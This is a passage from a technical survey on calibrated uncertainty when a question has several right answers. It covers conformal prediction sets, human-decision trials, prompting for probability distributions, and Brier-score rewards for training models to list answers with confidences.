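Conformal risk control extends the guarantee from a yes-or-no failure to a graded loss. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives its conditions as a bounded and monotone loss. For answer sets, this means that the loss stays within a fixed range and never rises when the set grows. The share of right answers missing from the set, which is one minus recall, meets both conditions. One picks the strictest threshold for which

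(sum of the losses on the calibration questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the losses can add up to at most 9. A set that omits one of three right answers adds 1/3, so 27 such sets would be acceptable if the others were complete. The guarantee is an average recall of at least 90%, which a model could meet by always omitting one of ten right answers, without ever giving a complete list. Someone who needs complete lists can calibrate on the highest scores instead, but they can reach that target only if the model usually samples every right answer.

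To limit false inclusions, Quach and colleagues also select individual sentences from the sampled X-ray reports, so that the whole selection is correct at a chosen rate. Selecting nothing would meet this guarantee, so they keep as many sentences as the calibration allows. The same approach could take a list of drugs that probably contains at least one correct drug and mark a shortlist within it whose drugs are probably all correct.

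Limiting the *share* of wrong answers is harder, because a stricter threshold can increase it. If the model's most confident answer is wrong and its second is right, dropping the second raises the share from 1/2 to 1. So conformal risk control doesn't apply directly. The testing procedure in conformal language modeling can still limit this share, because it checks each combination of thresholds separately.

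There may be no threshold that satisfies both a limit on omissions and a limit on false inclusions. If a model ranks an antibiotic above acetaminophen for treating a headache, any set that includes acetaminophen also includes the antibiotic, and fixing this requires a better ranking.

### Whether people decide better with sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with three tasks: recognizing objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments and classifying names in sentences. In each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of set contained the right label, but the conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

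On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given three labels. On the Reddit comments, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. The benefit was greatest when the set had only one label. When the researchers increased the average size of the Reddit sets from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

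The model's top label was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, so people would have been right more often if they had always accepted it. The same was true of the names. The trial didn't test whether showing only the top label would have helped people more than showing a set.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) made that comparison in a large online experiment. On easy images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than people who saw the top label or a fixed number of labels, and were sometimes less accurate. Sets helped somewhat on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. Each participant labeled 16 images, 12 of them unlike the training data (Epistemic Decisions Lab, 2024).

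Sets can also help some groups more than others. In the human experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), sets increased the differences in accuracy between groups on most tasks. Adjusting the sets to contain the right label equally often for every group increased these differences further, probably because it made set sizes less equal.

Hullman and colleagues point out that a conformal set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. A doctor who sees melanoma and psoriasis in the same set can't tell whether the probability of melanoma is 0.9 or 0.2, but might want to act differently in the two cases. Calibrated probabilities would provide this information.

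People can also help build the set. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a person proposes a set and a program revises it. The user can limit how often the program removes a right answer the person included, and specify how often it must add one the person missed. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to several rounds, which requires a new analysis because each revised set can influence what the person proposes next.

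## Prompting and training models to state several answers with probabilities

A conformal set doesn't show how likely each of its answers is to be right. The simplest way to find out is to have the model write a probability next to each answer. These probabilities should sum to at most one if only one answer can be right, but they can sum to more if several can be. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a medical model, gives probabilities that sum to one when it chooses among mutually exclusive diagnoses, and a separate probability for each finding on an X-ray, such as fluid around the lungs. Most prompts for ordinary language models don't distinguish between these two cases.

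### Asking for a distribution

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared three prompts:

1. Give one answer and a confidence.
2. Give two guesses and a probability for each.
3. Give every possible answer, with probabilities that sum to one. On open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above", which gets the probability of everything the model hasn't listed.

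The second prompt doesn't ensure that the probabilities are consistent, and in the paper's example they add up to 110%. For the second and third prompts, the researchers took the answer with the highest probability as the model's final answer and graded only that answer and its confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error on open-ended questions about trivia and medical cases.

| Model | One confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
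|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

For each model, accuracy varied by no more than 2.5 percentage points between prompts, so the better calibration cost little.

Both parts of the third prompt helped. Without "None of the above", the error rose from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B. The increase was probably larger for Qwen3-4B because the smaller model misses more of the plausible answers. Without the instruction to make the probabilities sum to one, GPT-4.1's error rose to 0.175. Rescaling the numbers afterwards with a program reduced the error to 0.125, but the AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.674. Dividing up the probability therefore seems to make the model reason about the alternatives, which rescaling can't do.

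The prompt works badly when a model can't easily generate alternatives. On olympiad problems, Qwen3-4B was right 73.4% of the time when it gave one answer and 67.0% when it had to give a distribution.

All of these questions have one right answer, so it makes sense for the probabilities to sum to one. On the headache question, the same instruction would prevent a model from giving both ibuprofen and acetaminophen a confidence of 0.95. The falling top-k confidences on MACE suggest that models may divide their confidence this way even without the instruction.

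### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling uses a similar prompt to get more varied answers. A chat model tends to repeat itself when asked many times for a single joke about coffee. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead ask for, say, five jokes at once with their probabilities.

They trace part of this repetition to the people whose ratings guide the model's training. If raters prefer familiar text, training favors the most typical of several equally good answers. Among such answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

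p(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where p is the distribution before this training, α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to p. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so the preference for typical text does seem to be real.

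They argue that the prompt works because the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is itself varied. In their test, direct prompts for US states kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a distribution instead, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' shares in a large collection of training text.

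These probabilities don't measure confidence that each answer is correct. The right number for California may be higher than the one for Vermont because people write about California more, but both are certainly US states, so both have an inclusion probability of 1.

On 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, verbalized sampling found more of the right answers than direct prompts or plain lists did, and nearly everything it produced was right. But much of the benefit may come from simply asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, separate requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities made more difference there. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues) also found that listing answers gives more variety than sampling them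 separately. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over a plain request for all answers. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 100 answers per question on a set of simple questions, the plain request covered 92.4% of the right answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt 89.3%.

Stated probabilities can still be useful when the goal is the distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on 100 survey questions with known shares of Americans choosing each option. Asking the model to play 100 different people gave shares with an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real ones. (This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, so it runs from 0 to 1.) Asking once for the whole distribution reduced the distance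 to 0.22.

Other researchers train models to draw separate answers in the right proportions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) does this for known mathematical distributions, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) for distributions stated in the prompt. Both methods need a target distribution, and there usually isn't one for a question with several right answers.

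### Rewarding an honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as an answer the model reliably gets right, and expressing uncertainty does not increase the reward.

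Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q as well, and subtract a Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If π is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is

π − [(q − π)² + π(1 − π)] = π² − (q − π)².

The expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence q equal to π, the chance that its answer is right. That reward is π², which rises with π, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.9 chance of being right earns 0.81 on average, and one with a 0.5 chance earns 0.25.

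The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here because a deliberately absurd answer can get a higher expected reward than the model's best real answer. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is π minus the entropy of the outcome. At π = 0.5 that is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 in nats, whereas an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets 0. Increasing the reward for correctness doesn't fully solve this, because the absurd answer still scores higher whenever the best real answer has a small enough chance of being right.

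Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. For each question, they removed none, one or both of these paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to answer. The new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the usual reward. On six other datasets, the average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after the usual training and 0.40 for the untrained model. Using a second model trained only to judge the answers gave errors of 0.07 on HotPotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but this requires running two models.

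*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Brier score without reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to each confidence level from 0% to 100%, and training minimizes the average Brier score over these levels, weighted by their probabilities. The expected loss is lowest when the model always states the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. For Llama-3.1-8B, this training reduced the calibration error on HotPotQA from 0.48 to 0.04.

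Another approach trains the model to predict how much its own answers vary. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha et al., 2026) measures the entropy of sampled answers, converts it to a probability of error using graded examples, and rewards the model for stating that probability. On trivia, this gave a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a reward based only on the Brier score, but a slightly lower AUROC (0.815 compared with 0.834). The target probability would likely be too high for the headache question, where the model's answers vary because two drugs are right.

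*SAGE* (2026) argues for distribution-based targets because a label on one response can't show whether the model would usually give that answer. This matters if the stated number is meant to describe the model's answer distribution. For an inclusion probability, right-or-wrong labels on many questions are enough, because a proper score is best on average when the stated probability equals the true chance of being right.

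### Rewarding several answers at once

Puri and colleagues extended this reward to lists in March 2026, and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *Escaping the Mode*. The model reasons once, then writes exactly K different answers, each with a confidence. Its reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score:

reward = Σ yᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

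A simpler version uses only the first sum, and the model states no confidences. If any two answers in a list are the same, the reward is zero.

The expected number of right answers is the sum of the listed answers' inclusion probabilities, so the first sum is highest on average when the model lists the K candidates with the highest inclusion probabilities. Adding the Brier score doesn't change this choice. If the model's confidence in each answer equals its inclusion probability πᵢ, the answer contributes πᵢ − πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/K on average, which always rises with πᵢ.

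When a question has only one right answer, a list of different answers can contain it at most once, so the first sum is 1 if the list contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. The average of this sum is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds.

When a question has several right answers, the list with the highest expected reward may not be the most likely to contain a right answer. For example, a and b might both be right in the same 60% of cases, and c in the other 40%. For K = 2, the list of a and b contains 1.2 right answers on average and has a 0.6 chance of containing at least one. The list of a and c averages 1.0 but always contains one. Someone who needs just one working treatment should therefore want a and c, even though a and b earn a higher expected reward.

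### What the training changed

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on three tasks:

- **Diagnosis:** the model reads a patient's symptoms and history, and the reference is a list of plausible diseases.
- **Altered HotPotQA:** each question has one right answer, but one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it are missing.
- **Coding:** the model writes short Python programs, and many different programs can pass the tests.

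The table covers models trained for correctness alone. "Separate samples" are three independent responses from a model trained to give one answer. "List, single-answer training" is the same model's response when the prompt asks for three answers. "List, multi-answer training" is the response from the model trained with the new reward.

| Task and method | Right answers | Tokens for three answers | Accuracy of top answer |
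|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, separate samples | 0.62 | 1,191 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis, list, single-answer training | 0.67 | 695 | 0.42 |
| Diagnosis, list, multi-answer training | 0.79 | 677 | 0.42 |
| HotPotQA, separate samples | 0.17 | 1,466 | 0.19 |
| HotPotQA, list, single-answer training | 0.23 | 551 | 0.17 |
| HotPotQA, list, multi-answer training | 0.27 | 544 | 0.19 |
| Coding, separate samples | 0.98 | 512 | 0.29 |
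| Coding, list, single-answer training | 0.95 | 695 | 0.35 |
| Coding, list, multi-answer training | 1.35 | 235 | 0.49 |

The "right answers" column has different units for different tasks. For diagnosis, it is the share of the three answers that are right. For coding, it is a count, so 1.35 means 45% of the programs passed. The HotPotQA figures for lists also seem to be counts, which here equal the share of lists that contain the right answer.

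On diagnosis, multi-answer training raised the share of right answers from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered the accuracy of the top answer from 0.50 to 0.42. With the calibration reward, multi-answer training also raised the share, from 0.65 to 0.77, and lowered top-answer accuracy, from 0.55 to 0.43. The top answer clearly improved only on coding.

### Which comparisons are fair

Scoring by the share of right answers favors separate samples over a list, because samples often repeat an answer and a list can't. Suppose pneumonia and bronchitis are both right. Three samples of "pneumonia" score 1, while a list of pneumonia, bronchitis and one wrong disease scores only 0.67, although it contains more information. Counting distinct right answers favors the list instead, because the rules force it to be varied.

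The two kinds of list are easier to compare because both normally contain three different answers. In that comparison, multi-answer training raised the share of right diagnoses by 0.12, the share of HotPotQA lists containing the right answer by 0.04, and the number of working programs by 0.40. Another reasonable test compares the same number of answers from each method. Ten lists of three from the multi-answer model contained about eight different diagnoses, compared with four in 30 separate samples. The lists also contained more distinct right diagnoses.

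For coding, the requirement that answers be different is weak, because programs count as different if their syntax trees differ. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three programs use the same method, converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths, but one takes more lines.

After multi-answer training, lists used 37% to 57% as many tokens as separate samples because the model doesn't have to repeat its reasoning. On diagnosis and HotPotQA, simply asking a model without this training for a list saved almost as much. On coding, the model saved tokens only after the training. Generating a list isn't always faster, because a computer can generate separate samples in parallel.

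Calibration is harder to compare between single-answer and multi-answer training, because errors pooled over three answers, or calculated for a whole set, depend on how many of the answers are different. Puri and colleagues therefore use these measures only to compare their two multi-answer models with each other. Single-answer and multi-answer training can be compared only on the calibration of the top answer.

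The diagnosis results are also inconsistent. For separate samples, the top answer is chosen at random from the three, so its accuracy should equal the share of right answers, but its accuracy was 0.50 and the share was 0.62. The two columns therefore probably use different standards for a right diagnosis, and the fall in top-answer accuracy may not be on the same scale as the rise in the share.

An appendix reports that 0.68 of the diagnoses in lists of three were right, rather than 0.79, on 5,000 test questions. If 0.68 is the comparable figure, the improvement over separate samples is 0.06 instead of 0.17. The appendix also gives shares of 0.78 for lists of two, 0.65 for four and 0.62 for five. Longer lists therefore contained more right diagnoses on average, about 1.6 in lists of two and 3.1 in lists of five, but also a larger share of wrong ones.

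### Confidences that sum to one

The calibration reward worked well for the top diagnosis, with an error of 0.01 after multi-answer training and 0.02 after single-answer training. It helped less on coding, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.53, respectively. On HotPotQA, multi-answer training did worse than single-answer training, with an error of 0.31 compared with 0.13.

Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's habit of making its three confidences sum to one, when calibrated ones would usually have summed to much less. They gave zero reward if the sum exceeded one but allowed lower sums. They expected that exploration during training might break the habit, but it didn't.

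Part of the reason may be that the reward penalizes overconfidence only slightly. Suppose the three answers have chances of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03 of being right, and the model states 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The extra penalty is (0.31² + 0.25² + 0.17²)/3, or about 0.06, whereas finding one more right answer adds 1 to the reward. Responses with confidences that matched the chances would therefore get only slightly more reward, and training can't favor such responses if the model never writes them.

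A "None of the above" option could make this habit useful. The model could give that option a probability of 0.73 and divide the remaining 0.27 among the three answers, keeping the total at one. Wang, Ma and Liu included this option in their reinforcement learning and penalized any distribution that didn't sum to one. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-4B's calibration error was 0.09 after this training, compared with 0.25 after training with one answer and one confidence. This is the reverse of the HotPotQA result, but the models, data and rewards differ too much to attribute the reversal to the option alone.

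It wouldn't help when several answers are right, because their inclusion probabilities can sum to more than one. The diagnosis model may still give confidences that sum to one in that case. In one of the paper's two printed examples, it gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. The reference list contained nine diseases, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The confidences in the other example also sum to one.

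If 77% of the listed diagnoses were right, calibrated confidences for three diagnoses would sum to about 2.3 on average. The low calibration errors reported for diagnosis are therefore hard to explain unless these examples are unusual or the calibration test used a stricter standard for a right answer. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that requires four diagnoses with probabilities summing to one, found that even models that included a plausible diagnosis often distributed their confidence poorly across the alternatives.

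### Rewarding answers with different strengths

Later work has questioned whether counting right answers is enough to keep a list varied. *Poly-EPO* (2026) samples several responses separately and gives them one shared reward based on what the group achieves. Unlike items in a list, these responses can't depend on each other's text.

In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) also have the model list several answers, but they reward the list differently. They use tasks with several partial scores, such as one for each step of a chain of reasoning. A program draws sets of random weights for these scores, finds the highest weighted score in the list under each set, and averages these highest scores to get the reward.

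For example, with two partial scores, a pair of answers that each get 0.7 on both would score 0.7 overall. A pair in which one answer gets 1 and 0 and the other gets 0 and 1 would score 0.75, because one of them does well under almost any weights. If the weights were fixed and equal, each answer in the second pair would score only 0.5, and training would discourage such answers.

The researchers compared this reward with ordinary single-answer training and with Puri and colleagues' multi-answer training for correctness. They scored each method by the best of 30 candidates, using fixed weights. On MuSiQue, a reading test that requires several facts, single-answer training scored 0.728, the earlier multi-answer training 0.633 and the new reward 0.832. On EUREQA, where the model must identify a chain of hidden names, the scores were 0.236, 0.267 and 0.279, in the same order. The earlier multi-answer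 training's lower score on MuSiQue shows that writing several answers in one response doesn't guarantee a better choice of answers.

On programming problems, single-answer training worked better than training with the new reward when the model had only one attempt. The new reward also requires partial scores that favor different answers. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, only the best answer in the list counts, so a list with one right headache drug gets the same reward as a list with three.
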